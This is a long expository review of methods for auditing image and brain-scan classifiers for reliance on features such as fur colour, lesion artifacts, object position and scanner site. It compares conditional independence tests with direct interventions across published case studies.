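Reimers and colleagues (2020) built a network whose only feature is visible in its weights. It classifies small images that show either a box or a cross. Dark pixels have a value of 0.0 and light pixels 0.9, plus random noise between 0 and 0.1 drawn separately for each pixel.

The network has one kernel, a 3 by 2 template that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The output depends only on the largest of these sums, and it is positive for a box and negative for a cross. The network has seven weights, six in the kernel and one constant, so it can detect only one small pattern. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly.

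Seven 3 by 2 patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them would be enough to solve the task. For each pattern, the measured feature was the sum of the pixels where the pattern is light minus the sum of those where it is dark, taken at the position where the pattern best matched the image.

The squared correlation (r²) between feature and output was 1.000 for the pattern that matched the kernel, and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six. Reimers and colleagues then computed partial correlations given the class, with a significance level of 0.05. The matching pattern had a p-value of 0.000 after rounding. The others had p-values of 0.384, 0.422, 0.608, 0.793, 0.949 and 0.980, so only the correct pattern was significant.

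The raw correlations are so alike because nearly all the variation in every feature comes from the difference between boxes and crosses. The noise in a sum of six pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.07, whereas a single pixel of the wrong colour changes the match by about 0.9. Among boxes alone, only the noise varies, and the network's output varies with the noise in the six pixels that its kernel matched.

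The correct pattern ranks first by raw correlation. But an auditor who had measured only one of the other patterns would have found an r² of 0.98 and had no reason to suspect that the network didn't use it. The conditional test would have given the right answer even if that pattern was the only one measured.

This experiment also has favourable conditions. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so patterns in different parts of the box are statistically independent within a class. If two patterns overlapped, they would share some noise, and a large enough sample would show a dependence on both. In photographs, even separate patterns can share lighting or texture. Reimers and colleagues could also choose partial correlation because they knew the relationships were linear, which an auditor of a deep network normally doesn't know.

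### Cats and dogs sorted by fur colour

That choice of test made a large difference in an experiment with real photographs. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs. All three were ConvMixers, a simple type of convolutional network, trained for 100 epochs on images resized to 128 by 128 pixels.

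To tie fur colour to the label, Penzel and Denzler asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, whether the animal in each picture had dark fur. They counted "no" as light fur, which their manual checks supported. They then split the data into one half with only dark cats and light dogs and another with only light cats and dark dogs. They trained the first network on both halves together. In its training images, 43.5% of the cats and 46.5% of the dogs were dark, so fur colour hardly helped to predict the species. They trained the other two networks on one half each.

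| Training data | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy on light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves ("unbiased") | 4,000 | 4,005 | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 1,740 | 2,141 | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 2,260 | 1,864 | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

The features these networks use aren't known in advance, unlike those used by the box-and-cross network. A network trained on dark cats and light dogs could learn to tell them apart by their ears and muzzles, and Penzel and Denzler describe its reliance on fur colour as a hypothesis.

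The accuracies are good evidence for that hypothesis. A network that ignored fur colour would do about equally well on both halves of the test set, while one that used only fur colour would get almost every image in the reversed half wrong. Each biased network gets a little under half of those reversed images right, so it probably combines fur colour with other features. "Fur colour" here also includes anything else that distinguishes the pictures LLaVA called dark, such as the breed or the exposure of the photograph.

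Penzel and Denzler applied the Jena method to all three networks, using the test set of about 2,000 images. Fur colour was a yes-or-no feature. For the background, they averaged the brightness of the four corner pixels. They ran three conditional independence tests at the 0.05 level, and "yes" in this table means that the test rejected independence:

| Feature | Network | Partial correlation | CMIknn | Conditional HSIC | Majority |
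|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur colour | Unbiased | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fur colour | Dark cats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fur colour | Dark dogs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Background | Unbiased | No | Yes | No | No |
| Background | Dark cats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Background | Dark dogs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

CMIknn, which counts neighbours, rejected independence every time, while conditional HSIC, which compares similarities, never rejected it. Penzel and Denzler followed the majority of the tests and concluded that all three networks use fur colour and only the two biased ones use the background.

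Two of the tests always disagreed with each other, so the majority result always matched that of partial correlation, which detects only linear relationships. The vote therefore did not safeguard against a badly chosen test here.

For fur colour, the accuracies show that conditional HSIC gave the wrong result. Comparing the two halves of the test set means comparing dark cats with light cats and dark dogs with light dogs, so the comparison is within each annotation. The network trained on dark cats is 48 percentage points less accurate on the reversed half, a difference of more than 25 standard errors. Its output clearly depends on fur colour given the species, as does the output of the network trained on dark dogs. Conditional HSIC detected neither dependence, and a poorly chosen kernel width is one possible cause.

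The finding that the unbiased network uses fur colour is probably a true positive. The network is 3.3 points more accurate on dark cats and light dogs than on light cats and dark dogs, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if cats and dogs are equally easy for it to classify. Dark fur therefore seems to move its output slightly towards "cat". When Penzel and Denzler darkened a dog's fur in a photograph, the network's score for "cat" rose, but not enough to change the prediction. Nearly balancing fur colour in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore it.

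The verdicts on the background are harder to check. When Penzel and Denzler changed the background brightness directly, the outputs of all three networks changed by small but statistically significant amounts. In ten pictures of dogs, the unbiased network's output changed the most, although the majority verdict is that this network doesn't use the background.

The biased networks may seem to use the background only because dim photographs have both darker fur and darker corners. An auditor could check this by holding fur colour fixed as well as species.

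### Checking the tests on simulated data

He and colleagues also found both false positives and missed dependences when they simulated data with known answers. In one simulation, the generalised covariance measure kept its false-positive rate low but failed to detect a real dependence. KCIT produced too many false positives when its regressions were poorly trained.

Before an audit, auditors can also simulate data that resemble their own and see which tests give the right answer. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) builds a similar task from dSprites, a collection of images of simple computer-drawn shapes. In one version, a second variable should add almost no information about the shape once the conditioning variable is known, and in the other it does add information. This checks the statistical test without involving a trained classifier.

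### Planting an object in photographs of skin lesions

Researchers can also insert an artificial object into real photographs. They then know which images contain it and whether a network could have learned from it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, planted a microscope-lens artifact in photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesions, after removing 795 images that already contained one. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanomas with the artifact from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

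To measure how much a network relied on the lens, they compared its balanced accuracy on test images with and without the planted lenses. The lenses added 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% and 7.0 points for the one trained at 90%. The second gain is larger partly because that network's test set contained nine times as many lenses. Dividing each gain by the share of melanomas with a lens gives about 2 points for the first network and nearly 8 for the second, so the second network still relied on the lens considerably more.

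Their auditing method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among the measured features and the annotation. If several of these explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most. It gives shares of variance instead of p-values, and it needs access to the network's internals for every layer except the output layer. In the output layer, the lens's share of the variance assigned to all the features and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

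Rane and colleagues then looked for false positives. They audited the network trained without lens images, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation. They also tried a linear probe, which measures how well a layer's activations predict a feature without conditioning on the annotation. The lens's share under the probe increased with the correlation and reached 12%. This result reproduces the introduction's confusion about classifier A with a real network and real photographs.

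In a second check, Rane and colleagues added a timestamp, which appeared in none of the training sets, to images that contained the lens. They audited the network trained with lenses in 40% of the melanomas, and ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Holding only the diagnosis fixed would probably have made the network appear to use the timestamp. Among melanomas, the timestamp appears on images with a lens, and the lens raises this network's melanoma score, so the timestamp would be associated with higher scores. The auditor also has to hold the lens fixed, which ICON does by including it among the features.

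Even these experiments partly assume which networks use the feature. A network trained only on photographs without a lens would not have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but the lens could still change the score, for example by covering part of the lesion. Scoring every photograph with and without the lens would show whether it changes each network's scores.

Planted objects also make the audit easier than natural ones. If researchers choose at random which melanomas get a lens, the lens is unrelated to everything else in the photograph once the diagnosis is fixed. Rulers are more common in this collection's pictures of melanomas, but they might also be more common next to large lesions.

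Another option is to remove the confounding from the test set. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds noise or small squares to skin photographs and chest X-rays. These features are associated with one class in the training data but are equally common in both classes in the test data. The paper uses this design to evaluate a training method, but it could also be used in an audit. On the balanced images, the annotation can't produce a raw association between the added feature and the output, so the auditor can check a conditional test's result by simply comparing outputs for images with and without the feature.

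### A simulation in which the features cause the annotation

Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation that is less favourable to conditioning. They generated 64 by 64 images of simple shapes with known causes and trained 90 networks on them. They measured how much each feature mattered by calculating the share of the variance in a layer that would come from changing that feature in the simulation. Of the 100 candidate features, 85 had no influence on the images.

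The annotation in this simulation is a collider. Three of the candidate features influence the annotation but not the image, so holding the annotation fixed can make them appear relevant.

Each auditing method received 500 images and 30 of the features. Rane and colleagues scored its error from 0, for a perfect match with the true importances, to 1, for complete disagreement. For the network's output, ICON had an error of 0.15. An older method had a slightly lower error, 0.14. It regresses the output on the annotation and all the supplied features, then measures how much worse the fit becomes when one feature is left out. The older method is closely related to a partial correlation with the other features held fixed, and it requires only the scores. ICON was clearly more accurate in the two layers before the output, with errors of 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative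 in each layer.

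## Audits of real classifiers from existing data

Audits of real classifiers have no known answer to check against, so the strength of their evidence depends on the sample size, how well the auditors measured the feature, and what else differs among inputs with the same annotation. The audits described here appeared between 2020 and 2024.

### The size and position of objects in photographs

In their 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues audited two published networks, ML-GCN and SRN, on the validation images from the 2014 MS COCO challenge. MS COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of objects from 80 classes, including sheep, kites and toasters. One photograph can contain objects from several classes, so a network gives it a separate score for each class.

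They measured an object's area as the share of the photograph it covers, and its position as its centre of mass. If a photograph showed several objects of one class, they added the areas and used the combined centre of mass. They tested each class separately with RCoT and, because they ran so many tests, used a significance level of 0.001. The table shows for how many of the 80 classes the score depended on each feature.

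| Feature | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

The difference between the vertical and horizontal results is reassuring, because ML-GCN's developers mirrored training photographs at random, which gave the network little reason to treat left and right differently. For ML-GCN, the left or right half mattered only for the class "mouse". This result could be a fluke, since 80 tests at the 0.001 level have about an 8% chance of producing at least one false positive. Chance could hardly explain the ten classes that depended on exact horizontal position. Mirroring doesn't teach a network to treat the centre and the edges alike, which may be why exact horizontal position mattered more often than the half.

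It is less clear what to do with photographs that don't contain the object. Its area is then naturally zero, but it has no position, and Reimers and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. The choice may not matter much. If every such photograph gets the same placeholder position, neither feature varies among them, and all the evidence comes from photographs that do contain the object. (This requires the test to remove the annotation's influence completely. Otherwise the jump from the placeholder to the real positions could look like a dependence.)

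The useful sample for each class is therefore much smaller than the whole validation set. An object appears in 1,267 photographs on average, but "hairdryer" and "toaster" each appear in fewer than 75. These are two of the seven classes for which ML-GCN's score showed no significant dependence on area, along with sheep, elephant, bear, giraffe and kite. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise hairdryers and toasters from their surroundings, and speculate that it may recognise the animals from only a part, such as the eyes. For hairdryers and toasters, a lack of statistical power is at least as plausible, because with 75 photographs a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 0.001 level.

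A network's score can also depend on area without the network treating size as evidence for a class. A larger elephant shows more detail, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin will usually give it a higher score. Enlarging the elephant would change the score, so the network uses size by the introduction's definition, but most people would just say that large objects are easier to recognise.

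Position has a more serious problem because it correlates with the type of scene. An aeroplane high in the picture is probably flying, while one near the bottom may be parked at an airport. If the network responds to the runway, its score will depend on vertical position among photographs of aeroplanes, even if it doesn't use position itself. Holding the aeroplane label fixed leaves the other 79 labels free to vary, so an auditor could at least check whether the dependence remains when those labels are also the same.

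Reimers and colleagues also used the counts to compare the two networks, and they prefer ML-GCN because its scores depend on position for fewer classes and on area for more. But a count of significant results doesn't measure how strong the dependences are. Two networks with nearly equal dependences can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and the difference between 51 and 54 classes is small. It would be better to compare how much each network's score changes with position on the same photographs.

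### Two species of sparrow

For their second audit in the 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues chose a network that identifies bird species and restricted it to white-crowned and white-throated sparrows. The two main visible differences are the white-throated sparrow's white throat markings and its yellow lores, the patches between the eye and the bill. The auditors measured the area and average hue of both, using all 120 photographs of the two species in a collection called CUB200. RCoT found no dependence at the 0.05 level:

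| Feature | p-value for area | p-value for hue |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lores | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| White throat markings | 0.404 | 0.330 |

Reimers and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use these features, which they find unsurprising because networks often rely on features that people find hard to interpret. However, the audit would probably have detected only a strong dependence. The markings vary only among white-throated sparrows, which leaves about 60 photographs if the species are equally common. With that many, even a simple correlation test would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, and an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.35. Runge's simulations also showed that RCoT's approximation is unreliable in such small samples.

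Hue is a poor measure of white markings, because pure white has no hue and the measured value mostly reflects the lighting or camera noise. The network was also trained on CUB200, so some of the 120 photographs were probably training images, whose scores may vary very little.

Birdwatchers look at whether the throat is white, not at how many pixels the white patch fills. Even a large new sample might not show whether the network does the same. If it does, its score could be equally high for every white-throated sparrow with a visible throat, regardless of the patch's area or hue. To test whether the network uses the presence of the markings, an auditor would need photographs in which some white-throated sparrows have them hidden, for example because the bird is facing away.

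### Skin lesions and the ABCD rule

The third real-world audit from 2020 tested whether a skin-lesion classifier used symmetry. The classifier followed a design that Perez and colleagues had presented at a 2018 workshop on skin images. It gave each lesion one score for melanoma and another for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth. Reimers and colleagues counted the perpendicular axes about which each lesion was symmetric and ran RCoT on the validation set of a 2017 challenge. Symmetry was significant for seborrheic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632).

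This is odd, because dermatologists look for asymmetry when they suspect melanoma. A year later, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in a larger study, *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias*. They audited 23 outputs. Nine came from melanoma networks and six from seborrheic keratosis networks, all following the design by Perez and colleagues. The other eight were the scores for eight diagnoses from one ensemble, a group of networks whose scores are averaged. The ensemble followed the winning entry in a 2019 challenge.

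For most features, they used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images. They ran three tests at the 0.01 level: partial correlation, a version of HSIC, and the fast conditional independence test (FCIT), which checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from another. They counted a feature as used if at least two tests rejected independence.

Four of the features were automatic versions of the ABCD rule:

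- Asymmetry was based on the number of perpendicular axes of symmetry (0, 1 or 2). An axis counted if the lesion and its mirror image overlapped by more than 90%.
- Border was 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter. It equals 1 for a circle and is smaller for ragged or elongated shapes.
- Colour was the number of colours present, out of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black.
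- Dermoscopic structures was the number of different structures present, out of five, in a separate set of 2,594 images with expert outlines.

Another four features were suspected biases: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the area of any colourful patches next to the lesion. The table shows how many outputs depended on each feature.

| Feature | Melanoma networks (of 9) | Seborrheic keratosis networks (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
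|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

(These counts come from the study's tables of individual test results. Its text gives slightly higher numbers for dermoscopic structures.)

A larger sample could explain why asymmetry became significant for melanoma, but not why the dependence for seborrheic keratosis disappeared. The 2020 result may have been a false positive, since a p-value of 0.022 only just passes a Bonferroni correction for two tests. The networks, images and tests also differed between the studies. The 2021 result is based on much more data, but the nine melanoma networks share three architectures and one training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations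 would be.

### Checking the skin audit with irrelevant features

Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should be nearly useless for diagnosis: the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the digit a handwriting classifier assigned to its outline, and the image's number in the archive. Only three of the 92 combinations of feature and output had a majority of positive tests. Two of these involved the archive number, which may indicate an image's source because images from one source have consecutive numbers. The majority vote therefore produced few obvious false positives.

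HSIC on its own did worse. It rejected independence in 7 of 69 cases, excluding the archive number, whereas a valid test at the 0.01 level would average about 0.7 rejections. This is possibly because the study subtracted each class's average from the feature and the output, then shuffled the residuals across classes. If both residuals vary more among melanomas, shuffling across classes can cause false positives, as in Shah and Peters's example, but shuffling within classes would not.

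This matters for the result on dermoscopic structures, where HSIC was positive for 20 of the 23 outputs and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues interpret the difference as a nonlinear effect, in which many different structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis. That is possible, but the test itself could also produce this pattern.

Measurement also limits the other ABCD results. Dermatologists score the border by how abruptly the lesion's colour ends in each of eight segments, whereas 4πA/P² measures only the shape of the lesion's outline. The colour count includes a colour even if it appears in only one pixel, so a reflection or a hair could change the count. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the melanoma networks' scores vary with the shape of the outline, but less evidence about whether they follow the ABCD rule.

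### Age, skin colour and colourful patches

The bias results are the most worrying part of the 2021 study, but they also have the most alternative explanations. The networks received only images, so any information about age had to come from the picture, such as from body hair. But many other visible features vary with age. HAM10000 contains seven diagnoses, and the annotation for a melanoma network may group the other six as "not melanoma". If the older patients in that group more often have growths that resemble melanoma, a network that responds only to the growth will give older patients higher scores. An auditor can avoid this by holding the exact diagnosis fixed.

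The measure of skin colour came from a square of 100 pixels in the top left corner of each image. A dim photograph makes that corner darker whatever the patient's skin colour, so this feature partly measures lighting.

For the colourful patches, Reimers and colleagues used the first 10,000 images in the archive, of which more than 9,000 came from a study of moles in children. Every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, so the comparison is entirely among benign lesions. Images with patches may also differ from the rest in the child's skin, the size of the mole and the camera. The dependence found in 22 of 23 outputs could come from use of the patches or from these other differences, so editing the patches themselves is a better test.

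The ensemble's training data included HAM10000, which also supplied most of the audit images. This overlap breaks the requirement for separate samples and could make the scores vary too little within each diagnosis. It may be one reason the ensemble showed no dependence on asymmetry.

### How dependence changes during training

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests throughout training to find out when a network begins to depend on a feature, which tests on the finished network can't show. They used RCoT, conditional HSIC and CMIknn at the 0.01 level and again took the majority result.

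The first test used a small network with 100 inputs, only two of which contained information about the class. At the start, the network's output depended on 26 of the inputs. After about 13 epochs (passes through the training data), it depended on three, and the network was as accurate as a linear classifier. Between then and epoch 45, accuracy stayed level for about 20 epochs while the boundary between the classes became sharper. From epoch 45, the output depended only on the two informative inputs.

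A second network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The features were an image's similarities to the average image of each of ten digits and ten types of clothing. As accuracy improved, the network used fewer features and came to rely mostly on similarity to three, eight and, unexpectedly, six. The CMIknn test indicated that the network used nearly all the features throughout training, which the authors regard as a failure of the test.

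The main audit used more than 33,000 images of melanomas and benign moles, and two copies of a network called EfficientNet-B0. One copy started training from random weights and the other from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The audit tested for use of the same 12 features as the 2021 study after each of about 1,000 training batches.

Here dependence increased during training instead of shrinking. Before training on any lesions, the copy with ImageNet weights depended on about a quarter of the features, including the colourful patches, while the other copy depended on almost none. After about 200 batches, both depended on roughly 60% of them. Penzel and colleagues suggest that complex features such as dermoscopic structures take time to learn. The early dependence on patches also shows that a dependence can arise without any learning of the task, because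 anything conspicuous in a picture can affect the output of an untrained final layer.

Both copies depended on all four bias features and strongly on colour. The copy that started from ImageNet weights depended more on the border, and the one trained from scratch depended more on dermoscopic structures. A second run from scratch gave similar results. Starting weights can therefore affect which medical features a network learns to use, but two runs from scratch and one from ImageNet weights are too few to show how general this is.

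Each class in this study contained only one diagnosis, so a mixture of benign diagnoses can't explain the dependence on age. But both copies also depended on the archive number, which means that their scores differed between image sources within a diagnosis. Age, skin colour and patches also differ between sources, so a network that responded to some other trace of the source could appear to use all three. The auditors could test this by comparing images that share both a diagnosis and a source.

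Penzel and colleagues claim only that information in the feature reaches the output, and they caution that the method can't show whether changing a feature would change a particular prediction. Their claim is weaker than the causal conclusion in the 2020 paper and easier to defend.

### Cauliflowers ready for harvest

Leaves often hide a cauliflower's head, which makes it hard to judge from the air whether the plant is ready to harvest. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) audited a network that predicts from drone images whether a plant will be ready within three days. The base model was 72.41% accurate. An adjusted version reached 88.14% by grouping saliency maps to find unreliable predictions and switching them to the other class. A third model, with ImageNet weights and no training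 on cauliflowers, served as a control.

The audit used 194 test images, eight features and the same three tests as the 2022 study, again at the 0.01 significance level. Because the sample was small, the auditors calculated RCoT's p-values by shuffling instead of using its usual approximation.

| Feature | Base model | Adjusted model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the head | Yes | Yes | No |
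| Average brightness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording date | Yes | No | No |
| Diameter of the plant | No | No | No |
| Amount of weeds | No | No | No |
| Plot, row and column (three features) | No | No | No |

They then drew conditional-effect plots with one panel for each class. Among plants that were not ready, the scores of both trained models rose with head diameter. The scores also rose once average brightness passed about 70, though less for the adjusted model. Among plants that were ready, brightness made little difference. The plots are more useful than the table because they show that bright photographs could lead the models to recommend harvesting too early.

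The models depend on head diameter, as a farmer would want, since farmers judge readiness by the head. But Penzel and colleagues note that the leaves cover the head, so the models must infer its size from something else. A plant four days from harvest and one three weeks from harvest both count as "not ready", but the older plant will usually have a larger head and other signs of maturity. A model that responds to any of those signs will depend on head diameter within the class. It may also depend on the recording date, because plants photographed later are more mature.

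Because farmers use the head, the feature also helps determine the annotation. Holding such an annotation fixed can create dependences, as in the two-coin example. The number of days until harvest, if known, would be a better annotation than two classes.

Date and brightness are also closely related, because the weather differed between recording days. Penzel and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduced the model's bias. Their plots support this, but the change in the test result for the date from "yes" to "no" is weak evidence by itself. The adjusted model's scores still rose with the date, though less steeply, and a modest reduction can move a p-value across the threshold. A direct test would compare the two models' slopes on the same 194 images.

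### Faces and emotions

Classifiers that recognise emotions from faces can be less reliable for some people than for others. In *The Power of Properties*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) examined several such classifiers on healthy people and on patients with facial palsy, weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles. They report that up to 91.25% of the changes in classifier behaviour they examined were statistically significant with respect to basic properties, including age, gender and facial symmetry. Surface electromyography, which measures muscle activity through electrodes on the skin, also significantly affected the predictions.

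*Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI*, a summary from the research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, reports that the classifiers responded more strongly with "happy" for women and underweighted "disgust" for men.

The 91.25% figure doesn't measure how large the effects are, and its reliability depends more on the number of people than on the number of images. Duncan (2024), writing for the camera maker 3dMD, describes the patient group as 36 people aged 25 to 72, eight of them men. Sex doesn't vary between recordings of one person, so thousands of images of these patients would still include only eight men.

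The annotation may also be too coarse. For example, it may record the emotion that people were asked to show, and women may have smiled more broadly than men when asked to look happy. A classifier that responded only to the breadth of the smile would then give women higher "happy" scores. Facial symmetry raises a similar problem, because palsy affects both the symmetry of a face and how well the person can form an expression. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) addresses symmetry with synthetic edits of faces.

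### Brain scans, intelligence and autism

Spisak used his partial confounder test on two public datasets to audit models that make predictions from brain connectivity, or how closely the activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. In the Human Connectome Project data, a ridge regression predicted the fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) of 999 healthy people. In the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) data, a logistic regression predicted the diagnosis of 402 people with autism and 464 without.

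For the intelligence model, he tested age and acquisition batch (the period of the project in which the scan took place). For the autism model, he tested imaging centre and head motion. Each test used 10,000 shuffled copies. All four features were significant (p < 0.0001).

Spisak then tried two common corrections, feature regression and ComBat. Feature regression predicts each connectivity measurement from the unwanted feature and subtracts the prediction. ComBat is meant to remove differences between batches of data.

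| Feature | R² with the target | R² with the uncorrected output | p after feature regression | p after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition batch | 0.032 | 0.071 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Age | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Head motion | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Every feature was more closely related to the uncorrected output than to the target. This is hard to explain if the target is the only link between the feature and the output, because neither model predicted its target well (R² between prediction and target was 0.095 for intelligence and 0.126 for autism). Later batches and younger people had higher predicted intelligence, and people who moved more had higher predicted probabilities of autism. Several centres had badly distorted predictions. Spisak warns that the uncorrected model might classify everyone scanned at Carnegie Mellon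 University as not having autism.

The batch effect is the least expected of these findings. Spisak suggests that the kind of people who volunteered may have changed as the project became better known. If so, the batch effect may reflect other differences between participants rather than anything about the scanner.

Of the eight corrections, only ComBat for centre left a significant dependence. It reduced the R² between output and centre from 0.169 to 0.05, but the partial test still gave p = 0.009. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625 for eight tests, so the evidence that ComBat failed is only moderate. Still, ComBat was designed for categories such as centres, and a researcher might easily have assumed that it had worked. For head motion, which is continuous, Spisak had to sort people into ten groups before applying ComBat.

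The p-values of 1.0 after feature regression may indicate overcorrection rather than a perfect result. They mean that almost every shuffled copy of the feature was at least as closely related to the output as the real feature. Some relation should remain, because the batches differ in measured intelligence and the centres differ in their share of people with autism. Removing it entirely enforces raw independence rather than independence given the target. The partial confounder test counts only shuffled copies whose association with the output is at least as strong as the observed one, so it can't detect an output that is less related to the feature than it should be.

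Correction didn't always reduce accuracy. For intelligence, R² rose from 0.095 to between 0.114 and 0.122. For autism, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 after either correction for the centre. Correcting for motion lowered it to 0.69 or 0.70. Part of the original accuracy may have come from motion, or the correction may have removed information about autism.

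Spisak considers any bias left in the corrected intelligence models safely negligible, given the sample of 999 people. His simulations support this for features that contribute about 4% or more of the output's variance, but they don't rule out much smaller effects.

### Agreement and replication

The most consistent finding across the medical and crop audits is that scores depended on the conditions under which the data were collected, such as the source of a skin image, the brightness of a drone photograph, and the centre, batch and head motion of a brain scan. The auditors chose many of these features because they already suspected them, so the high rate of positive findings doesn't show how common such dependences are, but it does suggest that these are good features to test first.

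The skin studies from 2021 and 2022 both showed dependences on age, skin colour and colourful patches, although the second used different tests and newly trained networks. The results for sex are less consistent, as a dependence appeared in 4 of 23 outputs in the first study and in both networks in the second. The two studies came from the same research group and share an image archive and feature definitions, so a difference between image sources could have produced the same false positive twice. A replication with images from a new hospital would be much stronger evidence.

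Results for the medically relevant features are less consistent across studies. The symmetry results reversed between 2020 and 2021. The 2021 study found little use of colour and suggested that networks may prefer shape, but both networks in the 2022 study depended heavily on colour.

In Spisak's brain imaging analysis, the age effect in predicting intelligence and the motion and centre effects in predicting autism agree with earlier reports he cites. But he describes the batch effect in the Human Connectome Project as not yet thoroughly discussed.

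## Changing the feature directly and watching the output

The skin audits couldn't show whether scores depended on the colourful patches themselves or on something else about the photographs that contain them. A more direct test is to add a patch to a photograph that has none and run the network again. This is an intervention, in which the auditor changes only X in an input and observes the change in Ŷ.

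### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels:

- Association (seeing): do dark melanomas get higher scores than light ones?
- Intervention (doing): what would the average score be if someone made every melanoma dark? This question concerns P(Ŷ | do(X = x)) instead of P(Ŷ | X = x).
- Counterfactual (imagining): this light melanoma scored 0.70, so what would it have scored if it had been dark?

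*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that these levels are almost always distinct, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Data from one level generally isn't enough to answer a question from a higher level, because another causal model fits the same data but implies a different answer.

Suppose every dark lesion in an archive has a ragged border and every light one has a smooth border. A network that uses only darkness could then give each image the same score as a network that uses only borders. No analysis of those scores could distinguish the two networks, with or without the annotation. Darkening a smooth-bordered lesion would distinguish them, because only the first network's score would change.

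Existing data can still answer an interventional question if the auditor adds causal assumptions. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, researchers can estimate the effects of interventions from randomised trials or by calculating them from a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities attached. Conditioning on the annotation relies on such a graph. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is topologically small.

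Counterfactual questions are normally the hardest to answer. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have behaved without the drug. An auditor can run a network on the same photograph as often as necessary, but it is hard to know what the photograph's pixels would have been if the lesion had been dark.

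### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a yes-or-no feature as

CaCE = E_g[Ŷ | do(X = 1)] − E_g[Ŷ | do(X = 0)],

where g is the process that generates the images. Statisticians call the same quantity an average treatment effect. The process g matters because pasting a car into a photograph of a street is a different intervention from parking a real car there before taking the photograph, and a network may respond differently to each. The definition also assumes that g can change one feature without changing the others, which is impossible if, say, two features can never occur together.

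Without the do-operator, the formula becomes the difference of conditional means, E[Ŷ | X = 1] − E[Ŷ | X = 0], which measures the raw association. Goyal and colleagues compared the two quantities on drawings of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and X was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they had generated the drawings, they could switch only the colour.

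| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network doesn't use colour. If the classes are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20 in the first row and 0.98 in the last. The observed 1.00 in the last row is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses colour, but switching the colour shows that it does.

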